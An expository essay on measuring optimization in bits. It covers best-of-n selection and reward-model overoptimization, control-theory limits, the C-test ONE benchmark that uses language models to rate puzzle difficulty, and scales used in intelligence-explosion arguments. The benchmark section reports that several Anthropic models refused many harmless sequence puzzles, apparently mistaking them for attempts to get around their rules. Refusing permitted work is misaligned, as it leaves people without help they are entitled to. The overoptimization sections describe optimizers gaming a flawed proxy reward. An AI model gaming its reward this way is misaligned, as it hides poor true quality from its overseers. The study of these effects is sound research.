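Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. They consider a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 is better. With 16 draws, the kept answer is almost certainly 1, and the true divergence is just under 1 bit, while the formula gives 2.65. More draws can't raise the divergence above 1 bit, but the formula's value keeps rising. The expected Yudkowsky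 score is also about 1 bit here, because half of all answers tie for best.

The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has more than a one-in-a-million chance, the error for n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. They also show that the kept answer beats a fresh draw with a probability of at most n/(n + 1). This limit is 94 percent for 16 draws and 99.9 percent for 1,000, so the probability levels off while the bits continue to increase.

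### More selection and worse answers

All three counts treat the ranking as given. In practice, the ranking often comes from a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how selecting answers with a fallible reward model affects their true quality.

Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then selected answers from a GPT-3 model by proxy score and checked their gold scores. They also trained the GPT-3 model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high proxy scores.

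With either method, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score generally continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fitted the gold score:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly that gain reverses. Both depend on the proxy, and larger proxies gave better results. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000.

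The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 1/4, R peaks at 1 after about 147 draws. At 60,000 draws R has fallen to 0.66, although selection has gained another 8.7 bits by the log₂ n count. The bits measure success by the proxy's preferences, even when the extra selection makes the result worse by the gold model's preferences.

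Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise varies as much as the quality. Half of the winner's advantage in proxy score is then noise. The best of 16 answers averages 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 1.77 if the ranking were perfect, but this average still rises with every additional draw. True quality can fall only if the errors are worst among the answers that score highest. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then gives high scores to answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

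They also warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. A model can change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds to the divergence without improving anything, while a small, well-aimed change can make a large difference. Because the gold model stood in for human judgment, the experiment couldn't show errors that arise when people's labels don't match what they want.

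#### What later work found

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of training data can support. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If an optimizer learns about quality only from M pairwise comparisons and may move at most K nats from the baseline, its average gain is at most

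σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. For the best of 16, K is 1.84 nats, so the limit is 1.92σ, not far above the 1.77σ that a perfect ranking achieves. Gains thus grow only with the square root of the divergence. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the baseline can't raise the limit at all.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion, and increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 answers per question. The peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40 percent over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

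Researchers disagree about how general the rise and fall is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier theoretical work as showing that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An imperfect proxy isn't enough to cause a fall. For example, a proxy that rates every answer 5 points too high still ranks them perfectly. So any claim that the pattern is inevitable needs further conditions on where the proxy's errors lie.

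Other work tries to prevent performance from falling as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the fall to unusual answers that appear when n is large and were rare in the reward model's training data, and it makes the selection more pessimistic. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary best-of-n sampling is optimal for win rate against other answers when n is well tuned. It also offers a variant that limits how far selection can move from the baseline, so that drawing more answers doesn't reduce performance.

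### How much one bit of observation can add

The gains from comparison data are limited because, more generally, an optimizer can't select for differences it has no information about. Touchette and Lloyd proved a related limit for devices that control physical systems in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They measure control by how much the device reduces the system's entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the system's state.

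They compare a blind controller, which acts without observing the system, with one that observes it first. If I is the information in bits that the observing controller's state carries about the system, then

entropy reduction with observation ≤ maximum blind reduction + I

Each bit of observation can thus add at most one bit of entropy reduction. In their example, a system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy, because flipping a random bit leaves it random. A controller that sees the state can flip it only when it is 1, so the system always ends in state 0 and its entropy falls by one bit. A blind controller could do the same if it had a reset button that always set the state to 0.

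A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves the limit by grouping all the cases in which the observing controller takes the same action. Within each group, the controller behaves like a blind one facing a narrower range of starting states, so it can't exceed the maximum blind reduction. Observation helps only by sorting the starting states into these groups, which adds at most I bits to the reduction.

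The maximum blind reduction must be taken over every possible starting distribution, not only the actual one, because observation can narrow the distribution to one on which a blind action works much better. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the theorem from entropy to a wider class of cost functions.

A system can lower entropy without achieving its goal. A thermostat stuck at its highest setting, for example, may also make the temperature very predictable. Touchette and Lloyd say that control takes more than limiting entropy. Before seeing their work, a researcher on an online forum asked a similar question about optimization, namely whether observing k bits can add more than k bits of optimization. The researcher imagined giving a system a randomly chosen goal and measured optimization as the number of bits someone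 could learn about that goal from the outcome. By this measure, a system that can steer the world into whichever of eight distinguishable states its goal requires has 3 bits of optimization.

An observation can add far more bits of optimization than it contains. Suppose a machine accepts a million-bit instruction only with the correct 50-bit password and otherwise does nothing. Without the password, a guess succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so the user controls roughly a billionth of a bit on average. With the password, the user controls a million bits, so 50 bits of observation have added almost a million bits of optimization.

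This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. If the password were fixed in advance, a blind controller that always entered it could replace a million random bits with zeros. The maximum blind reduction for this machine is therefore about a million bits, and the theorem allows observation to add 50 more.

Knowing a single bit can greatly increase the number of bits someone controls. Suppose a machine carries out an n-bit instruction only if its last digit matches a hidden random bit. Someone who knows the hidden bit controls n − 1 bits, while someone who doesn't know it loses half the instructions and controls only about n/2. The researcher guessed that knowing one bit can do little more than double the number of bits someone controls, but didn't prove it.

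One participant objected that locks are artificial, and that a short code doesn't produce huge results in most of the world. Another replied that Maxwell's equations take few bits to write down and made electronics possible. The objector answered that such equations describe laws, not the present state of the world, and that people needed the results of many experiments to find them.

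## A test that uses language models as the reference machine

Finding a rule such as Maxwell's equations from data is an inverse problem, in which an answer is easy to check but can be very hard to find. Optimization power measures in bits how improbable a result is, but bits can also measure how much searching an inverse problem requires. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses these bits to grade puzzles for AI systems, including puzzles that no system can yet solve, and claims that the bits form a ratio scale.

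### Levin complexity and universal search

The computer scientist Leonid Levin published the underlying result in 1973. His universal search solves an inverse problem by running all possible programs and checking what each one produces. Some programs never stop, so the search works in rounds and gives every program a limited time. In round k, a program of ℓ bits runs for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so each additional bit halves its time. If a program of ℓ bits needs τ steps to produce and check a correct answer, the search finds that answer after a total of about

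2^ℓ × τ steps

give or take a small constant factor. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Levin complexity is the lowest value of the sum among all programs that print x on the reference machine U:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) : U(p) = x }

For example, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps counts as about 30 bits, which corresponds to a search of about a billion steps. A 25-bit program that runs for 32 steps counts as the same number of bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of search steps.

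Achille and Soatto (2025) explain in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that universal search is slower than the best specialized program for a task by a factor that doesn't depend on the instance of the task. But that factor is 2 to the power of the program's length in bits, so if the best program is 100 bits long, the search may take about 10³⁰ times as long. Knowledge reduces the factor, because a solver that has seen parts of a solution before can describe the whole more briefly. Achille and Soatto prove that the maximum speed-up from training data, counted in doublings, equals the number of bits of information the data share with the solution, so 30 shared bits can make a search about a billion times faster.

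Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once a search has found a program for x whose length plus log₂ runtime is b bits, any program with a lower total must be shorter than b bits and stop within 2^b steps. Only finitely many programs meet both conditions, so a computer could in principle run them all and find the exact minimum.

### The original C-test

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Levin complexity to build the C-test, in which a person or machine continues a sequence of letters. They generated the sequences with short programs in a minimal programming language. To set the difficulty of each sequence, they searched the possible programs for ones that produce it and took the lowest Levin complexity they found.

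They also required each sequence to be "unquestionable", meaning that all programs of about the same complexity that produce it must continue it in the same way. Hernández-Orallo gives the example a, b, b, c, c. One simple rule writes the nth letter n times, so the next letter is c. Another writes a single a and then every letter twice, so the next letter is d. The test therefore can't use this sequence without showing more letters.

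According to *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), people's results in preliminary experiments correlated with the calculated difficulty of the sequences and with their IQ scores. The difficulty measure thus helped to predict which sequences people would find hard, even though it used no data about people.

The minimal language contained no knowledge, so a program for it would have to spell out the names of the months letter by letter, although most people find the sequence easy to continue. Levin complexity also depends on the reference machine in a way that K does not. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that the invariance theorem holds for Kt only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time. A simulation that takes ten times as many steps adds only 3.3 bits to the logarithm of the running time, but one that squares the number of steps doubles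 the logarithm, so no constant limits the difference.

### What a description costs

The new test, C-test ONE, replaces the minimal language with a language model, so a program is now a description in ordinary words or pseudocode. The model reads the description, reasons in writing and outputs the next terms of the sequence. Hernández-Orallo cites proofs that language models are computationally universal if they can keep writing and rereading text without limit. But in the test the model may write at most 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some rules that it could run with a higher limit count as failures.

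The length of a description in tokens would be a poor measure of its cost. The model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so at a fixed rate each would cost about 17 bits, whether it was predictable or not. Instead, a token to which the model gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, as in the code for the horse race. The cost of a description is the sum over its tokens:

c(p | s) = Σ log₂(1/probability of each token, given s and the tokens before it)

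Here s is the part of the sequence already shown. Including it makes descriptions cheaper when the sequence itself suggests them. The difficulty of continuing s with the terms y is then

Kt(y | s) = min { c(p | s) + log₂ τ : the model, given s and p, outputs y }

where τ is the number of tokens the model uses, including its reasoning. If the model can continue the sequence without any description, c is zero and only the time term remains.

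### The months in reverse

Item 0049 shows how the test works. The software asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, to invent a rule about the months of the year that involved one piece of knowledge and three operations. Gemini's rule was to take the nth month, reverse its name, keep the first three letters and add n. This gives

yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5, enu6, …

Validation tests whether the rule is clear. Gemini received the rule again in a separate context and reproduced all 71 terms of the sequence, so the item was valid.

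Gemini then wrote shorter versions of the rule and 16 rival rules that agree with the opening terms but continue differently. One rival uses the whole name for months with fewer than five letters, which gives enuj6 instead of enu6. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, served as a reference machine and assigned each description a length in bits. The shortest description of the whole sequence was 128.3 bits long. A rival would disqualify the item if it was at most 20.6 bits longer than that, the length of the shortest way to add an exception to a rule. With five terms shown, the limit was 148.9 bits and the shortest rival was 159.5 bits long, so the item was unquestionable.

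The model assigns these description lengths without the shown terms in its context. If the context included them, the rival "repeat the input forever" would have a description length of almost zero, and every item would fail.

For certification, Qwen3-14B saw the first five terms and had to produce the next 20 with as cheap a description as possible:

| Description | Cost (bits) | Tokens used | Correct terms |
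|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| nth month | 38.4 | 6,000 | 4 |
| Month names reversed | 39.5 | 1,792 | 20 |
| English month names reversed | 44.2 | 2,496 | 20 |

Without a description, the model treated the letters as numbers and looked for differences between them. The description "Month names reversed" was enough because the five terms already showed the three letters and the counter. Adding the time term of log₂ 1,792, or 10.8 bits, brings the item's difficulty to 50.3 bits.

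Two other reference models also certified the item, but both needed a full rule, rather than a short hint, to continue the sequence. This brought the difficulty to 113.5 bits for Qwen3-8B, a smaller version of the same model, and 127.7 bits for Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model about as large as Qwen3-14B. The difference between 50.3 and 127.7 bits corresponds to a factor of more than 10²³ in search time.

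The models under test received the same five terms and had to give the next five. Twelve models made three attempts each, and 21 of the 36 attempts were correct. The six strongest models were right every time. The most common wrong answer repeated the five groups of letters with new numbers.

### How the twelve models did

Hernández-Orallo generated 151 items, of which 107 were valid. Qwen3-14B certified 51 of them, Qwen3-8B certified 32, and Phi-4-reasoning certified 38. The tested models ranged from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. An attempt counted as correct only if all five terms were right.

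With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, success fell steadily as difficulty rose:

| Difficulty (bits) | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.87 to −0.67. The correlation was weaker with Phi-4-reasoning (−0.72) and Qwen3-8B (−0.53), which certified fewer of the hard items.

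Levin's time term contributed almost nothing to this result. Without it, the correlation would have been −0.78 instead of −0.79. The term is at most 13.6 bits, at the limit of 12,000 tokens, while some descriptions take more than 300 bits. The number of bits needed to encode the shown terms alone, without any rule, gives a correlation of −0.68, and with so few items the difference from −0.79 could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives more support to the general idea that less probable text makes puzzles harder than to Kt in particular. Hernández-Orallo keeps the time term for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in tasks that require longer reasoning.

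A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results falls to 50 percent success. Hernández-Orallo compared these abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many models' results on many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.76 for the ten models on both lists. This agreement is notable because the C-test abilities come from only a few dozen sequence puzzles, although a sample of ten models leaves much room for chance.

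Some scores combine answers from more than one model. Three Anthropic models refused many of the puzzles, perhaps because their safety filters misclassified cryptic sequences as attempts to get around their rules. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model. Other models seem to have supplied about two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1.

### The claim to a ratio scale

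Hernández-Orallo argues that bits have an absolute zero and add up, so ability in bits is on a ratio scale. The appendix on scales tests this by comparing reference machines. Kelvin and Rankine temperatures both start at absolute zero, so one is always the same multiple of the other. If ability in bits works the same way, changing the reference model should multiply every ability by the same factor, without adding a constant.

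The data fit a proportional relationship well. For each pair of reference models, Hernández-Orallo fitted a straight line to the twelve models' abilities. The lines missed zero by 7, 1 and 3 bits, all within the margin of error, and forcing them through zero hardly worsened the fit. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and abilities under Phi-4-reasoning were about the same as those under Qwen3-14B. The appendix presents this as an empirical check, not a proof.

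The difficulties at which models fall to two-thirds success allow a similar comparison:

| Tested model | Qwen3-8B as reference | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4-reasoning as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 194 | 129 | 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with substitutes | 167 | 116 | 130 |
| GPT-5 nano | 127 | 88 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89 | 59 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 69 | 59 |
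| GPT-5.6 Sol divided by Haiku | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol minus Haiku | 106 | 60 | 66 |

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 varies from 60 to 106 bits depending on the reference model, but the ratio of their scores stays close to 2. Some rankings also change. GPT-5.6 Sol leads under both Qwen models but falls behind Fable under Phi-4-reasoning, and Haiku leads Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only under Qwen3-14B.

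Ratios are much less stable when one of the models is weak. Depending on the reference model, Qwen2.5-1.5B falls to one-third success at 33, 11 or 9 bits and GPT-5.6 Sol at 283, 190 or 178 bits, so the ratio between them is about 9, 17 or 20. When the weaker model's figure is near zero, a shift of a few bits changes the ratio greatly, and the gaps of up to 7 bits in the fitted lines are large enough to have this effect.

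The figures for strong models under Qwen3-8B are partly extrapolated. The hardest certified item has a difficulty of 190 bits, so no item tests the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls to two-thirds at 194 bits and one-third at 283. The six strongest models all have ability scores at or above that item's difficulty. The factor of 1.46 therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

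The set of certified items also differed across the three reference models, so changing the reference model changes both the scale and some of the items measured on it. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning have only 28 certified items in common, and most of these are easy.

The comparison with Kelvin fails on individual items, because the factor for converting Kelvin to Rankine is the same for every object. A sequence that begins with o-1 and o-2, the pay grades of American officers, measures 66 bits under Qwen3-14B and 8 under Phi-4-reasoning. One built from the units of prayer in the five daily Islamic prayers measures 12 and 103 bits respectively. The abilities are proportional only because such differences largely cancel out over many items, so a different selection of items could give different factors. The invariance theorem gives no reason to expect proportional abilities either, since it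 allows a different shift for each item.

Even perfect proportionality would not show that the scale measures ability in equal steps. If every ability under one reference model is 1.46 times the ability under another, the squares of those abilities are also proportional, with a factor of 2.13. A scale of squared bits would therefore pass the same test, but on that scale a model with twice as many bits would be four times as able. Preferring bits to squared bits requires a reason other than this test.

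Hernández-Orallo finds that reason in universal search, where each additional bit doubles the number of steps. This gives item difficulty a clear meaning, but model ability a less clear one. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 50 percent success at about 160 bits under Qwen3-14B, but it had at most 16,000 tokens (about 2¹⁴) for each answer, so it certainly did not run a search of 2¹⁶⁰ steps. In Achille and Soatto's terms, most of the difference would have to come from what the model had learned in training. Ability in bits would then partly measure how much more useful knowledge a model has than the reference model.

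### Why the measured difficulty is an upper bound

Kt is defined as a minimum over all descriptions that work, but the software tries only a handful. An exhaustive search for a 50-bit description could require running the reference model about 10¹⁵ times. Kt is computable in principle, but in practice the test uses the lowest value anyone has found, much as the size of a compressed file is used to estimate K.

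This can inflate the result, as it did for item 0049. The software scored "Months reversed" at 38.0 bits and "Months spelled backwards" at 37.2 bits but never ran them. Both mean almost the same as the winning description and would probably have worked, so the true difficulty is likely to be at least one or two bits lower.

The error can be much larger near the top of the scale. Two of the ten items above 190 bits have descriptions that spell out whole lists, such as the days of the week or the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved these two items on 78 and 61 percent of attempts, and a longer search had already lowered the measured difficulty of both. If every estimate were too high by the same percentage, the ratios between abilities would stay the same. But the software may overestimate the difficulty of complicated items by a larger percentage, which would stretch the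 scale towards the top, where the strongest models are.

An item can also be easier to answer than its rule is to find. Item 0003 has a complicated rule about chemical elements and a measured difficulty of 201 bits. But the test shows 60 terms, and by then the sequence repeats in blocks, so a model can copy the right answer without finding the rule. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right answer every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol found most of the rule but failed every time.

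The search for rival rules is also incomplete. Hernández-Orallo later found that three of the 51 items certified by Qwen3-14B allow a simpler reading than the intended one. One uses the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), but it shows only Fibonacci numbers below 10, so nothing indicates that only the last digit counts. Without these three items, the correlation between difficulty and success strengthens from −0.79 to −0.84.

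A puzzle with a low Kt can also be hard to solve. A one-line rule could scramble numbers with a standard cipher and run quickly on a computer, but its output would give no hint of the rule. Universal search would still find the rule within its guaranteed time, but a model that looks for patterns would find none. The reference models can't work out a cipher in their written reasoning, so descriptions of this kind fail certification and the test avoids such items.

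### Human language as a yardstick

C-test ONE is absolute in the sense that it can rate an item's difficulty without a population of test-takers. Its scale doesn't drift as IQ norms do, because the reference models are fixed files that anyone can run again in ten years. Human norms are still built into every difficulty rating, however, because the reference models learned from human writing which descriptions are probable.

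One item cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The terms shown include only four tastes, so the solver has to know that the fifth is umami. Most models that got it wrong went back to "sweet" after the fourth. A machine that had never read about human food could fail this item even if it were extremely good at finding rules.

Hernández-Orallo chose human culture as the reference to avoid an arbitrary reference machine, and acknowledges that the test items are in English and lean towards Western culture. Other languages and cultures would require different models, and so a different scale. Human culture is a reasonable choice for testing systems that work with people. Like Legg and Veness's suggestion of a reference machine with built-in knowledge of the world, it gives up independence from human culture.

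The choice of reference model also creates a small bias. On the 28 items that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning certified, each model's difficulty scores predicted its own successes better than the other model's scores did. The two sets of scores predicted the successes of the twelve tested models about equally well. Hernández-Orallo therefore never ranks a reference model on its own scale.

In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) try to keep human culture out of their test, which they call "human-agnostic", by using binary and number sequences. To estimate complexity, they run a very large set of small programs and record how often each short string appears as output, since strings that short programs can produce appear more often. They then combine these values to estimate the complexity of longer strings.

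In one experiment, three models built for forecasting had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. When the sequences followed a hidden simple rule, the best model was right 70 percent of the time, and the other two barely reached the 50 percent expected from guessing. In another experiment, language models had to write a formula or program that generates a given sequence. As the sequences became more complex, the models increasingly wrote programs that just printed the sequence digit by digit. The models in that experiment included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations older than those in C-test ONE, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

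A test without cultural content still depends on a reference machine. SuperARC's estimates rely on small programs and short strings, the case in which Vitányi thought the ignored constant could be larger than the complexities themselves. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) defends the method by arguing from its results that the reference machine matters much less than the theory allows, unless someone deliberately designs a bad one. C-test ONE partly supports this claim, since the rankings of the twelve tested models had a correlation of at least 0.92 between any two reference models. Its complexity estimates for single items don't support the claim, even though all three reference models are ordinary language models that nobody designed to disagree.

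Hernández-Orallo also objects that SuperARC uses a fixed collection of sequences and doesn't check whether they have other plausible continuations. A short binary sequence can fit several equally simple rules, so a model may lose credit for a continuation as reasonable as the intended one.

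## What the measures say about rates of growth

No agent can score higher than AIXI on AIXI's own reference machine, so Υ can't keep growing exponentially. Suppose AIXI scores 0.75 on some machine and the best existing system scores 0.25. If the best score doubled every year, it would pass AIXI's within two years. Even at 2 percent growth a year, it would reach AIXI's in about 55 years. So if someone answers Thorstad's demand for a quantity by naming Υ, the exponential growth they predict must eventually stop.

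How long exponential growth could last before then depends on the starting score. In the 2007 version, environments that reward every agent keep all scores above zero and may allow only a few doublings. In Alexander and Hutter's version, where an agent that ignores its rewards scores zero, a machine could start at 0.001 and double its score about nine times before reaching 0.5.

### A gap that halves every year

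Suppose that each year's best system halves the remaining gap between its predecessor's score and AIXI's:

| Year | Υ | Rise in Υ | Gap to AIXI | −log₂ of the gap | 1 divided by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 100% | 1/4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 25% | 1/8 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 10% | 1/16 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.719 | 4.5% | 1/32 | 5 | 32 |

The score rises more and more slowly, the negative base-2 logarithm of the gap between the score and its upper limit rises by one a year, and the reciprocal of that gap doubles every year. All three measures rank the systems in the same order, but someone could plot the score to argue against accelerating growth or the reciprocal to argue for it.

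Υ is an expected reward, which is a reason to prefer the first. A system that tosses a fair coin to choose between the year-0 and year-4 systems has a score exactly halfway between theirs. On the logarithmic scale the halfway point would be 3, but the mixed system's gap is 17/64, which gives only 1.91. So if we care about expected reward, progress in this example is slowing down.

The other two scales can still matter for particular purposes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, compares a system's reliability with its mean time between failures. A system that gets half its tasks right fails once every two tasks on average, and one that gets 31 out of 32 right fails once every 32. If reliability reaches 100 percent, the time between failures becomes infinite on the same date, although nothing infinite has happened in the world.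 The same could happen with the "time horizon" published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system could still lack skills that the test doesn't cover.

The chance of completing 20 steps without a single error follows yet another curve. If the reliability of each step rises from 1/2 to 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and 31/32, the chance of finishing the whole job rises from about one in a million to 0.3, 7, 28 and 53 percent. This growth speeds up at first but later has to slow down, because the chance cannot exceed 100 percent. Υ treats the 20-step job as an environment with its own reward and weight, so it has no separate term for the need to avoid errors.

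Those weights also affect the shape of the curve. Suppose that each year's system masters every environment up to one bit more complex than its predecessor could manage, and scores nothing in the rest. If the environments of each length together weigh half as much as those one bit shorter, the gap halves every year, as in the table. But if the environments of n bits together weigh 1/(n(n + 1)), the gap after n years is 1/(n + 1), so it takes nine years to shrink to a tenth and 99 years to shrink to a hundredth. Two reference machines can differ in this way over a limited number of years, even though the systems being tested extend their skills at the same steady pace. A slowdown in Υ may therefore mean only that the remaining environments have little weight, even if designing better machines is among them.

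### Steady growth in bits

Bits behave differently because they are logarithms. An optimizer that gains ten bits a year on some task first hits about a one-in-a-thousand target, then one in a million, then one in a billion. Its score rises linearly, while the improbability of its results grows 1,024-fold every year. If the score grew exponentially, the improbability would grow faster than exponentially.

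Bits add up when someone solves independent tasks, as lengths do when we lay planks end to end, and this is one argument for plotting them. But we could describe the same tasks equally well by multiplying their improbabilities. The choice between adding and multiplying is a convention, and it determines whether ten more bits a year counts as steady or explosive growth. Growth on a single task also has to end. An optimizer that gains ten bits a year on a Rubik's cube reaches the maximum of 65 bits in the seventh year.

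C-test ONE uses language models to rate the difficulty of puzzles in bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the result "a well-founded scale to really quantify the pace of AI progress" because a linear increase in bits corresponds to exponential growth in search. Suppose successive systems have abilities of 40, 80, 120 and 160 bits. The absolute gain stays at 40 bits, the percentage gain falls from 100% to 50% and then 33%, and the search effort grows about a trillionfold at each step. The test results can't rule out a scale of squared bits, on which the absolute gains would increase.

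Hernández-Orallo chose bits because of the theory of universal search, but the tested models improve in another way. A blind search with ten times as much computing power each year would gain only 3.3 bits a year. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both available for the same experiment, yet they are 60 bits apart when Qwen3-14B is the reference model and 106 bits apart when Qwen3-8B is. At 3.3 bits a year, a blind search would need 18 years to cover the first gap and 32 years to cover the second. The difference in bits is a real difference in which puzzles the two models solve, but it doesn't measure how much more searching the better model does or how much more computing power its developers used.

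The test could still track progress if testers kept the items and the reference model fixed and measured new systems as they appeared. Ability scores under the three reference models were roughly proportional, so a claim such as "ability rose by 20 percent this year" might hold under all three, though the number of bits gained would differ. Testers would first need to add harder items, because the strongest models have already reached the top of the certified range.

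### The quantity in arguments for an intelligence explosion

Arguments for an intelligence explosion rarely use these measures. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumption that Good's argument needs in order to apply to each new generation of machines. According to this "proportionality thesis", whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion. If a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer is also a 10 percent better designer, its successor can be 10 percent more intelligent again. Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent increase might lead to an increase of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 percent.

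When the gap halves with each new system, its reciprocal doubles, as the thesis predicts. But the gains in Υ shrink from 100 percent to 25, 10 and 4.5 percent, much as they do when the thesis fails. So whether proportionality holds depends on the scale, unless someone measures design ability separately and shows which scale it follows.

Chalmers avoids having to define intelligence. His argument for an intelligence explosion needs only some capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with more G. If other abilities we care about correlate with G, they will increase too. But G still has to be measured on a ratio scale. And if the other abilities only tend to be higher when G is higher, we can't infer from an explosion in G how fast they will grow.

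In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Here "optimization power" means the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. It differs from Yudkowsky's optimization power, which is measured in bits. Recalcitrance is the effort that each unit of improvement requires. If a system supplies its own design effort in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant and hyperbolically when recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence.

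Recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit, depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose that design effort in four successive years is 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, and that intelligence rises from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each unit of intelligence takes one unit of effort, so recalcitrance is constant. If we instead measure intelligence by its base-2 logarithm, it rises by one unit a year, and recalcitrance doubles every year. People who agree about every machine and the work that went into it may therefore disagree about whether machines are getting harder to improve, because they use different scales.

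Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the rate of growth as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. It asks how much each round adds when a system uses better hardware or algorithms to do more cognitive work, and that work produces still better hardware or algorithms. Yudkowsky considered evidence from human evolution and from improvements in computer chips and chess programs. Inputs such as brain volume and computing speed often have natural units, but the returns need a unit too. For chess programs, this again means choosing between Elo points and odds of winning.

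#### Speed without a higher Υ

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers, asks what an intelligence explosion could mean and distinguishes it from a speed explosion. If a whole simulated society moves to faster and faster computers, outside observers see its members think faster, but the members notice no change in themselves because everything around them speeds up too. Υ would not change either, because it does not depend on speed. Hutter also considers possible upper bounds on intelligence, and in his own theory AIXI provides one.

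*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a simple model by Solomonoff in which AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. After four years, speed would be infinite. If the systems only became faster, their Υ would not change during those four years.

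By contrast, the logarithm of speed would also become infinite after four years, because it rises by one with each doubling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* generalizes this result. It calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too, and points out that similar measures either become infinite at the same time or not at all, though their growth can differ in almost every other way.

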